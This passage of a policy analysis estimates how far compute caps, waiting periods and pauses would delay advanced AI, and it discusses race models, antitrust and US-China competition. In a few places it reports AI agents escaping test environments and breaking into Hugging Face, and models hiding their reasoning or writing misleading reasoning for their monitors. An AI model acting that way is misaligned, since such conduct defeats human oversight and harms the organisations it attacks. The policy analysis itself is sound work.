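For example, if β is 1 and research effort falls 3.6-fold, *N* is the square root of 36, or 6, and the slowed company's methods are 1.7 times as efficient. The slowdown is close to *q* if ideas barely get harder (β close to zero), and approaches the full tenfold if they get harder extremely fast, because better methods then can't make up for missing chips.

The simulations treat AI development as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which is much slower with few chips, so a cut would probably slow them somewhat more than simulated. An earlier cut slows development a little less. If it comes two years before AI can replace software engineers, the median slowdown is about fivefold.

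### Research compute caps

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the takeoff by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

A rough calculation accounts for the year of delay. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, a 4.3-fold cut slows it about threefold, and six months of progress would take about eighteen months.

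A simpler model by the economist Li Gan gives a shorter delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, that the company's compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. At full speed half of all compute goes to capabilities research. If that share falls to *x*, the takeoff lasts

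t = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(x / 0.5)) months.

Halving the share to 25% lengthens the takeoff by 4.1 months, to 22.1 months. A 15% cap lengthens it by 7.4 months, or about nine if the company starts from Larsen and Dean's 64%. Lengthening it by a full year requires a cap of 7.7%.

The delays are modest because the company keeps buying chips, and any cap set as a percentage lets research computing power grow with the company's total. Without that growth, halving the research share would cause a delay of 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

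Imperfect auditing would shorten the delay further. On their proposal's website, Larsen and Dean judge their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%. Gan's formula would then give a delay of 5.2 months instead of 7.4.

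### Waiting periods

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

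The total delay can be longer than a single wait because delays accumulate. While a new model is held back, an older model does the research more slowly, so the next model arrives late and is then held back as well.

The loss also grows as progress speeds up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that AI speeds up research tenfold between the start and end of the takeoff. If AI ability has covered a tenth of the range between those points since the permitted model was the newest, research is 1.26 times slower than it would be with the current newest model. If it has covered half the range, research is 3.2 times slower. At full speed, ability in Gan's scenario rises slowly for a year and then covers the upper half of the range in the last three months. A 90-day wait therefore slows research only slightly at first, but a great deal near the end.

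In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but they conclude that his proposals would not.

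Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the takeoff would delay the company's full automation of AI research by about two weeks and its automation of white-collar work by four. He also values the practice it would give the company. However, the wait would delay only Anthropic, so the first dangerous system could still be built elsewhere without delay.

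### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Although this is longer than a 14-day wait, Lifland puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay.

Postponing a training run by six weeks has a small effect mainly because research continues. Suppose the run would have taken 90 days. If methods improve threefold a year, they get 14% better in six weeks, and the postponed run reaches the same effective compute in 79 days, recovering 11 of the 42 lost days. If methods improve tenfold a year, it recovers 21 days. Meanwhile, the company can use the idle chips for experiments or for more post-training of existing models, which continue to help with research. The postponement also happens only once, while a waiting period delays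 every new model.

This measure may still be worth taking for security. But as a way to slow progress, it has the same weakness as capping training without capping research. The company loses some time on one training run but keeps nearly everything that would improve the next one.

### Caps and waiting periods compared

A cap slows research from its first day, while a waiting period has most of its effect later. elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

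In Gan's scenario, a government could delay the takeoff by a year either by cutting the research share from 50% to 7.7% or by requiring companies to do their research with models 21 months old. A 21-month wait is far longer than any Amodei has suggested, which is one reason to prefer a cap on the research share if the aim is to gain a year quickly.

SB 27 would use both measures. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could delay dangerous advanced AI by "a year or so", though they call this estimate quite optimistic. It depends on how the legislature fills in the bill's blanks and whether it keeps the exemption for smaller models.

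The table collects the estimates.

| Measure | Milestone delayed | Delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of compute from about 2028 | One-month software tasks, 50% reliability | About 4 years | AI labour cannot replace experiments |
| Slower growth of compute from about 2028 | One-month software tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years | AI labour cannot replace experiments |
| Tenfold cut in research compute | Every later milestone | Progress about 6 times slower (3.5 to 8) | Compute stays frozen after the cut |
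| Research cap of 15% from January 2027 | The takeoff | About a year | Companies comply, and the takeoff would otherwise be very fast |
| Research share halved to 25% | End of the takeoff | 4.1 months | 18-month takeoff, with compute doubling every six months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Covers every improvement from January 2027 |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Covers every improvement from January 2027 |
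| Waiting period of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | AI Futures Project's takeoff model |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | The company keeps to it throughout the takeoff |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | The company keeps to it throughout the takeoff |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | AI Futures Project's takeoff model |
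| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Research continues in the meantime |
| SB 27's cap and waiting period | AI development in general | A year or so at best | Strict numbers and no easy way around them |

### What chip export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers already work under a shortage somewhat like the one a research compute cap would create. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The gap between individual companies can be wider. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

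Yet China lags the United States by only four to eight months, according to the AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing.

The Chinese lag is hard to reconcile with a sixfold slowdown. If two developers started level and one had a tenth of the other's compute, the one with less would take a year to make the progress its rival made in two months. It would be ten months behind after one year and twenty months behind after two. Taken at face value, the lag suggests that the models greatly exaggerate the importance of compute.

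But Chinese developers can distil American models, learn methods from published research and from people they hire, and in some cases steal them. Epoch AI discusses distillation and talent as ways for companies with little compute to keep up. A follower with a tenth of the compute can stay close if the leader has already run the expensive experiments. An American leader under a cap would have nobody ahead to copy, so the same shortage should delay it much more.

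The size of China's chip shortage is also uncertain, because Chinese companies can use chips they bought before the controls, smuggle in new ones or rent machines abroad. They also have less money than their American rivals, so they would probably have had less compute even without the controls. Nobody knows how much compute China would have had otherwise, which makes the effect of the controls impossible to measure.

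Measuring the lag in months has two further problems. Comparisons of released models leave out the stronger models that American companies keep for themselves. And when the frontier advances faster, the leader covers the same difference in ability in fewer months, so the lag can seem to shrink even if the gap in ability hasn't narrowed.

Parrack expects the American advantage in compute to matter more as AI improves, because a company with more chips can run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. If so, a compute shortage would delay a company more during a takeoff than the lag so far suggests.

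Export controls are therefore decent evidence about a limit that binds only some developers, but weak evidence about a limit on the leaders. A ninefold disadvantage has left a capable follower less than a year behind. In their proposals for pacing the American frontier, Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the models available to distil would be less capable and the methods available to steal would be worse. The short Chinese lag supports this, because it is hard to explain without a lot of copying.

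### How far to trust the estimates

Each delay is the difference between the dates from two runs of the same model. It is more reliable than either date because errors that move both dates by the same amount cancel out. Errors about the strength of the research loop still affect the delay, because a cap or a waiting period changes that strength.

Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from the current speed of improvement in methods, which outsiders can't observe well. Another important input is how strongly progress responds to compute for experiments, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers. Those researchers know the work well, but hardly any of them have seen what happens when a frontier company loses most of its chips.

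Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their model used to rely on METR's time horizon to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers. Nobody knows what time horizon that would take, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. If AI makes engineers twice as fast today, three doublings would make them nine times as fast. This method is closer to what they want to predict, but it depends on estimates of the present speed-up, which people judge poorly.

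Expected arrival dates matter even more. In August 2026, the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had hardly moved. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they all expected fully automated AI research in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest of the group, had until then given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His median is now May 2027, one month after SB 27's limits would begin.

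A cap adds less calendar time when the takeoff is short. Slowing progress threefold adds a year to a six-month takeoff but four years to a two-year one. People who think the AI Futures Project's dates are much too early should therefore expect a cap to bring more delay than the group estimates, provided it lasts long enough. If the dates are right, a law that takes effect in 2028 would come too late to delay full automation.

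Changing one assumption can move the dates by more than any of the proposed measures would. ronbodkin built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI systems must learn to judge whether a gain on a test will matter in real use. This skill is hard to train because success is hard to measure. With no regulation, the takeoff ends in June 2027 if the skill improves as fast as other research skills, but 20 months later, in February 2029, if it improves at a sixth of that rate.

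The estimates are also less independent than their number suggests. Members of the AI Futures Project built the takeoff model, published most of the results, proposed the caps and advised a co-sponsor of SB 27. They want a long slowdown, so they might be quick to accept a result that makes Amodei's measures look weak. To their credit, they also say that their own cap would probably not be enough. Gould and Bostock checked the arithmetic but used the same model, and Gan took the length of the takeoff from the group's judgments. Only Whitfill and colleagues' forecast has a separate basis, but it leaves out the loop that the other measures aim to slow.

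Under almost any assumptions, a permanent cut in research compute would delay dangerous AI longer than a short wait on every model, which would delay it longer than holding up one training run. Whether a 15% cap would delay it by six months or two years is much less certain.

### What a year of delay is worth

Delay reduces danger only if something useful happens in the meantime. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The monthly danger that people permanently lose control of AI is

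danger = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where *h* is the danger from models already in use, *k* the danger from each step to a stronger model, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down reduces the second danger per month but not in total, since developers still take every step. It also prolongs the first. The gain has to come from *S*.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in loss of control, and that a well-run system of safety assessments would cut that to 40%. Gan starts from these estimates and models the assessments as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. For the risk to fall to 40%, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

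A 75% chance corresponds to a total danger of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. Twelve months of safety research reduce that to 36% of its original value, or 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, since models already in use remain slightly dangerous. The total is then 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance, because 1 − e^(−0.511) = 0.40. The value of the year is therefore an input to the calculation, and nobody has measured it.

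In the model, a month's delay at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. Later delays help less, and after month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff a pause does more harm than good, because the AI systems in use are already dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to protect. If the company moves its research compute into safety during a 12-month pause at the start, the risk falls to 15% instead of 40%.

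A later pause could be better if stronger models made safety research more productive. When Gan let this productivity triple over the takeoff, the best time to pause was still the start. The best time moved to month 9.2 only when half of the early knowledge also became useless for later models. Pausing at that point left a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

Companies can also get some of the benefit without any delay. In Gan's paper on the allocation of compute, a company moves compute from serving customers to safety and leaves the compute for capabilities research unchanged. Safety gets more than a third of all compute at first and less later. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, no milestone is delayed, and customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Many people would start with an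 even lower estimate, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. From that starting point, a year's delay lowers the risk by far fewer percentage points, even if the proportional reduction is the same.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how productive safety research is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Gan shows why this matters. Suppose a government wants to keep the danger below about 5% a month and limit the delay to a year, so that the takeoff lasts at most 30 months. The final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge. If all compute went to safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months, and removing the excess would take 17.2 months. If safety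 research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, so no policy could meet both limits within the 30 months available.

If safety research achieves nothing, Gan finds that a cap that delays the takeoff by a year raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, while a waiting period that delays it equally raises the risk by 16.8. The waiting period adds most of its time near the end, when people are living with the most dangerous models. Minimum shares for customers and safety, which act as a research cap, reduced the risk by 15 to 71 points across ten versions of Gan's model in which safety research works in different ways. A waiting period raised the risk by as much as 12 points in some versions and lowered it by as much as 36 in others. It worked well where safety research became more productive as AI improved, or where the danger continued after the takeoff. A government that expects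 AI to do most of the useful safety research therefore has a reason to prefer a late delay. Otherwise a cap is the better choice, because it adds more time early.

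## A race in which developers cut safety short

In a race that cuts safety short, developers who would each prefer to be careful train, use or release AI systems too early because a rival might do so first. One of those systems then turns out to be dangerous in a way that the skipped tests or safeguards would have caught. A company that holds a model back for longer tests bears the full burden of the delay, while everyone shares the extra safety. If its rivals don't wait too, it may lose customers without making the world much safer.

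A reckless developer can look the same from outside as one caught in a race, but it would skip safety tests even without rivals because it considers the danger imaginary. A regulator would have to treat the two differently. A developer caught in a race has reason to welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, and to report rivals that break it. A reckless developer will look for ways around it, so the regulator needs inspections and penalties.

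Developers can cut safety short when they release a model or when they first use it themselves. Early release exposes the public to misuse, but outsiders can at least test the model and warn others about its dangers. Early use inside the company is harder to see, and the model may escape control before anyone else knows that it exists. Companies gain revenue from release and faster research on the next model from internal use. A rule that delayed only releases would leave those research gains available, and companies would compete harder for them.

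### How a rival changes the best choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a developer down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

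A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. Now suppose one of them cuts its precautions to 0.8. It wins 68% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54. The other developer then does better by cutting too, which gives the first a reason to cut further. They stop at 0.5, where neither gains by changing alone. For *n* developers, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this resting point is

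s = μ / (e × n)

or full precautions if the result is above 1. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each developer expects 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful.

The table also includes two cases calculated from the same assumptions. In the first, one developer binds itself to full precautions. In the second, a law requires both developers to take precautions of at least 0.9.

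| Situation | Precautions | Expected payoffs | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully careful | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0% |
| No rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% |
| One developer binds itself | 1 and 0.82 | 0.33 and 0.54 | 12% |
| Law binds both | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 10% |

Each developer would still like to cut its precautions below 0.9 under the law, but both are much better off than they would be without it. An executive can therefore sincerely ask the government to forbid what the company is doing, even if unwilling to stop first.

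One-sided restraint also works better in the model than people often assume. When one developer binds itself to restraint, its rival no longer needs to cut safety so far, and even the careful developer does better than when neither is bound. But a promise is not enough, because once the rival has settled at a safety level of 0.82, the careful developer could raise its own payoff from 0.33 to 0.43 by dropping its level to 0.70. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut less in the first place.

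With five developers instead of two, precautions fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two developers' enmity is lowered to 0.5, both take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-developer example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each developer learns its own capability, because one that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. The chance is also 67% if everyone's capability is public, because the leader must cut back on safety whenever a rival is close behind. Transparency laws therefore need some care. An auditor could tell the public how thoroughly a company tests its models without revealing how far its research has progressed.

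A later model, in *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), has developers compete over many rounds, and those that skip precautions move faster but risk setbacks. If a developer can win soon, skipping precautions benefits the developer but harms society, so regulation helps. If winning would take a long time, a strict rule can do harm under some conditions by discouraging risks worth taking. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) adds that cheaper precautions may not make anyone much safer, because competitors can spend the saving on more powerful systems.

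Precautions can also save time, which the argument above does not account for. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken out of test environments, and the company notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity. To the extent that carelessness leads to setbacks like these, a developer has a selfish reason to be careful even in a race. But this incentive is too weak to rely on, because the worst failures mostly harm other people.

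### Evidence from inside the companies

The best-documented cases of shortened testing concern OpenAI's releases. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May 2024 (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test*). It launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

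Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week with the model o3. Testers of GPT-4 had been given months, and one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may be true, and shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, but a week of testing would probably miss an ability that takes two months to find.

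OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This resembles the developer in the table that binds itself and then reconsiders. It is better evidence of competitive pressure than the shortened tests are, because Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as the reason. Still, Anthropic later delayed a training run by six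 weeks though no law required it, so it was still willing to wait after dropping the commitment.

Employees' statements suggest that many people in the industry would prefer to go slower. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible (Lifland et al.). Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said that many executives express more fear in private than in the press.

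Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies about unreleased models. They described these models as very hard to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

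The companies disputed little of this. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may hold back even at a cost. Anthropic's reply bears on one remedy that employees are debating, which is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but the companies could keep using each model to build the next, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from unreleased models.

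Mills's sources are anonymous and mostly describe fears about what executives will do. Several worry that managers will put profit before safety, but this is only partly evidence of a race, since a company without competitors could do the same. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames competition for market share and investors' money, which makes the desire for profit hard to separate from the pressure to race. Some decisions also favored safety despite the competition. In September, at the height of its rivalry with Anthropic, OpenAI cancelled the release of the model Parrack discusses because of safety concerns.

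Amodei thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward both better safety and superintelligence, and that the safety at the "top" is still far too weak. Amodei's account is plausible for practices that are inexpensive and easy to copy. It is less convincing for delay, because a company that doesn't delay gains ground on those that do.

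### Equal rules and the antitrust problem

Within one country, a law can change developers' incentives directly. If one company finishes a model on 1 March and its rival on 15 March, and both must test for 60 days before using their models, the first can start on 30 April and the second on 14 May. The leader keeps its two-week lead, and neither company gains by skipping the tests unless it can hide that it skipped them.

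The companies would still race in ways the law doesn't restrict. They would try to finish training sooner if there were a waiting period, and look for methods that use less compute if research compute were capped. If the law requires a set number of days of testing, a company can fill them with shallow tests. Equal rules therefore protect the precautions that an inspector can measure, while the pressure to cut others remains or grows. The rules also have to cover everyone who could win the race. For example, a smaller company with efficient methods could stay below SB 27's $1 billion spending threshold and move ahead of the companies that wait.

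Voluntary agreements could come sooner than a law, but US antitrust law is an obstacle because it forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and says that some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

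Companies that publicly support an AI slowdown risk being sued. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. If public statements were enough to prove a conspiracy, companies would have to stay silent about the one measure that might help them all. That outcome seems unlikely, but even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against talks about a slowdown.

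Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies allowed to agree on how slowly to release models could also use that permission to keep prices up and newcomers out. Karpf objects to self-regulation for a similar reason. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and had just had two profitable quarters. A rule that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader most. Amodei's concern may still be genuine, as Karpf grants, but this benefit is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules.

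In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for instance, that companies may share the results of dangerous-capability tests but may not discuss prices or launch dates. Even then, an agreement to slow down would carry antitrust risk. A law avoids that risk, because companies that obey the same statute have not agreed to anything with one another. Legislation is therefore the most practical and legitimate way to bind all American developers to a slower pace.

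### What happens if only the United States slows down

American law does not bind Chinese developers, so an American slowdown could shift the danger from America to China. Amodei believes it would also increase the danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his argument that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided an accident, he thinks they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

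That lead is short. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), estimates six to nine months. Anthropic thinks that cracking down on distillation and export-control evasion could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give the companies more time.

Suppose the American lead is eight months and American progress falls to half its speed. If Chinese developers keep their current pace, they catch up after 16 months. American companies will have made eight months' worth of progress by then, so the frontier will be eight months late, which is Amodei's limit. The delay would be longer if a slower American frontier left Chinese developers less to copy, as Lifland and colleagues expect. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its old speed, they would catch up after 32 months, and the frontier would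 be 16 months late. If it fell to half, they would never catch up. Displacement therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese developers copy.

Parrack answers the displacement objection mainly by pointing to the ninefold American advantage in computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he estimates that this advantage makes the American company's research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of 3.5. The American company could then cut its research compute by about 70% and still match its rival's speed. If it now uses 64% of its compute for research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and the Chinese company uses the same share, the American company could reduce its share to 18%. The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean consider is only a little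 stricter.

The calculation treats copying as unimportant, although it currently matters. Parrack also recognises that China might pool its chips in one project. Suppose four American companies shared the nine units of computing power equally and China put its single unit into one project. Each American company would have 2.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project but, by the square-root rule, only 1.5 times the research speed. Antitrust law might stop the American companies from pooling their computing power. Estimates of the national advantage also vary, from seven to one (Wang) to ten to one (Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*).

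Astral Codex Ten argues that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back by perhaps 1% or 2% in the race, a small loss beside a tenfold advantage. That is a fair answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of competition with China. It doesn't settle the question for a strict research cap, which would slow progress about threefold by the estimates in the previous section.

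A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the technology behind it. According to RAND Corporation research that Parrack cites, frontier companies are not on course to protect their models from a determined state. A state that stole the weights or the methods could close most of the gap almost immediately. American companies might keep their lead longer by slowing down and using the time to improve security than by racing, but a cap alone doesn't require them to use the time that way.

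The race model suggests another way to look at the lead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford precautions of

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity of the follower, who has to decide whether to gamble on overtaking. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can afford precautions of 0.2 if the follower regards defeat as equal to disaster, and 0.4 if it regards defeat as half as bad. How safely the United States can proceed thus depends partly on what Beijing expects to happen if it loses.

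Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which argued that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while they still could. He also thinks Amodei is inconsistent to fear that AI will escape human control yet assume that it would obey the Chinese state. The objection has some merit, although Amodei treats the two as separate dangers, and a government could face either. Amodei overstates the contrast between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

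### Slow down, pause or press on

Amodei wants the United States to slow AI development at home while keeping its lead. The policy's great advantage is that it can start without other countries' consent. The United States would set a pace for its own companies, maintain its export controls and negotiate with China from a position of strength. He thinks the time would be well spent now because researchers can study real failures in today's models. It would not have been well spent in 2023, when models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone in a serious way. Studying their misbehaviour then would have been like doing "experiments on bacteria" to understand human psychology.

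A domestic slowdown works if a year or two is enough. If many years are needed, as Lifland believes, no American lead is long enough for a domestic slowdown alone to bring the risk down to a very low level. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The deals he has in mind include his own group's Plan A and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race on, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

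Pausing before a deal is reached would carry a limited risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, so Chinese negotiators could try to wait the Americans out, and the American position would weaken every month. But the Americans would keep most of the world's AI chips, and Chinese leaders would know that the Americans could switch those chips back to research. A pause of a few months to test whether a deal is possible looks like a reasonable gamble for anyone who shares Lifland's view of the danger, but an indefinite one-sided pause, which he doesn't propose, does not.

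Leicht prefers pacing to a pause. He would let governments choose the speed of AI development, going faster when security is good and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions. He thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. By the end of a pause, rivals may have caught up, unused chips may have piled up, and the public may have lost patience with a precaution that seemed to prevent nothing. A government that has used up its political support on an early pause may also be unable to act when the danger is plainer. With pacing, a government never has to make a single, conspicuous decision to restart.

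wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, adds a financial argument. Rapid growth in investment drives much of today's progress, and investors would not easily return once a pause had broken the momentum. The pause would turn into an "AI winter", in which only the slow improvement of chips remained, and humanity might never build superintelligence at all. For wolajacy this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who puts the risk higher could read the same prediction as an argument for a pause, because it would last longer than planned. The prediction also conflicts with the fear of an overhang. A sudden jump after the pause requires companies to keep buying chips, and a winter requires them to stop.

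The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the most balanced account of the costs in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and that humanity may not survive if developers don't have that time. Anyone who accepts that this could happen but rules out restraint is, he says, in effect planning to die if it does. At a minimum, he wants governments to build "the brakes", so that they could stop development if the evidence became strong enough.

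But he also lists several ways restraint could do harm. An international system might concentrate power over AI in very few hands, or help authoritarian states gain ground. A badly judged slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He adds that agreeing on a halt is easier than agreeing on how to end it. To approve a new model together, countries would need to examine it, which would probably require sharing methods that each wants to keep secret. Yet they can't put off the decision for long, because better methods keep increasing what can be done with any chips outside the agreement. This is a serious problem for Lifland's plan and a smaller one for Amodei's, in which each country would approve its own models for as long as the lead lasted.

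Governments have so far agreed on very little of this. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and will share alerts about serious incidents. They accepted no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company could honour the Call and still train or use a dangerous model ahead of its rivals. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. As a smaller step, the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei.

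## Dangerous AI built with little or hidden computing power

A training cap could fail in two ways, even if every government signed it and meant to keep it. In low-compute development, researchers improve their methods until a dangerous model takes less computing power to train than the cap allows. The people who train it may not know that it is dangerous. In covert development, a state or a group secretly does a forbidden run, using methods that everyone already has. Inspectors are the main defence against covert development, but they can do little about low-compute development because there is nothing illegal for them to find.

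### How fast methods improve

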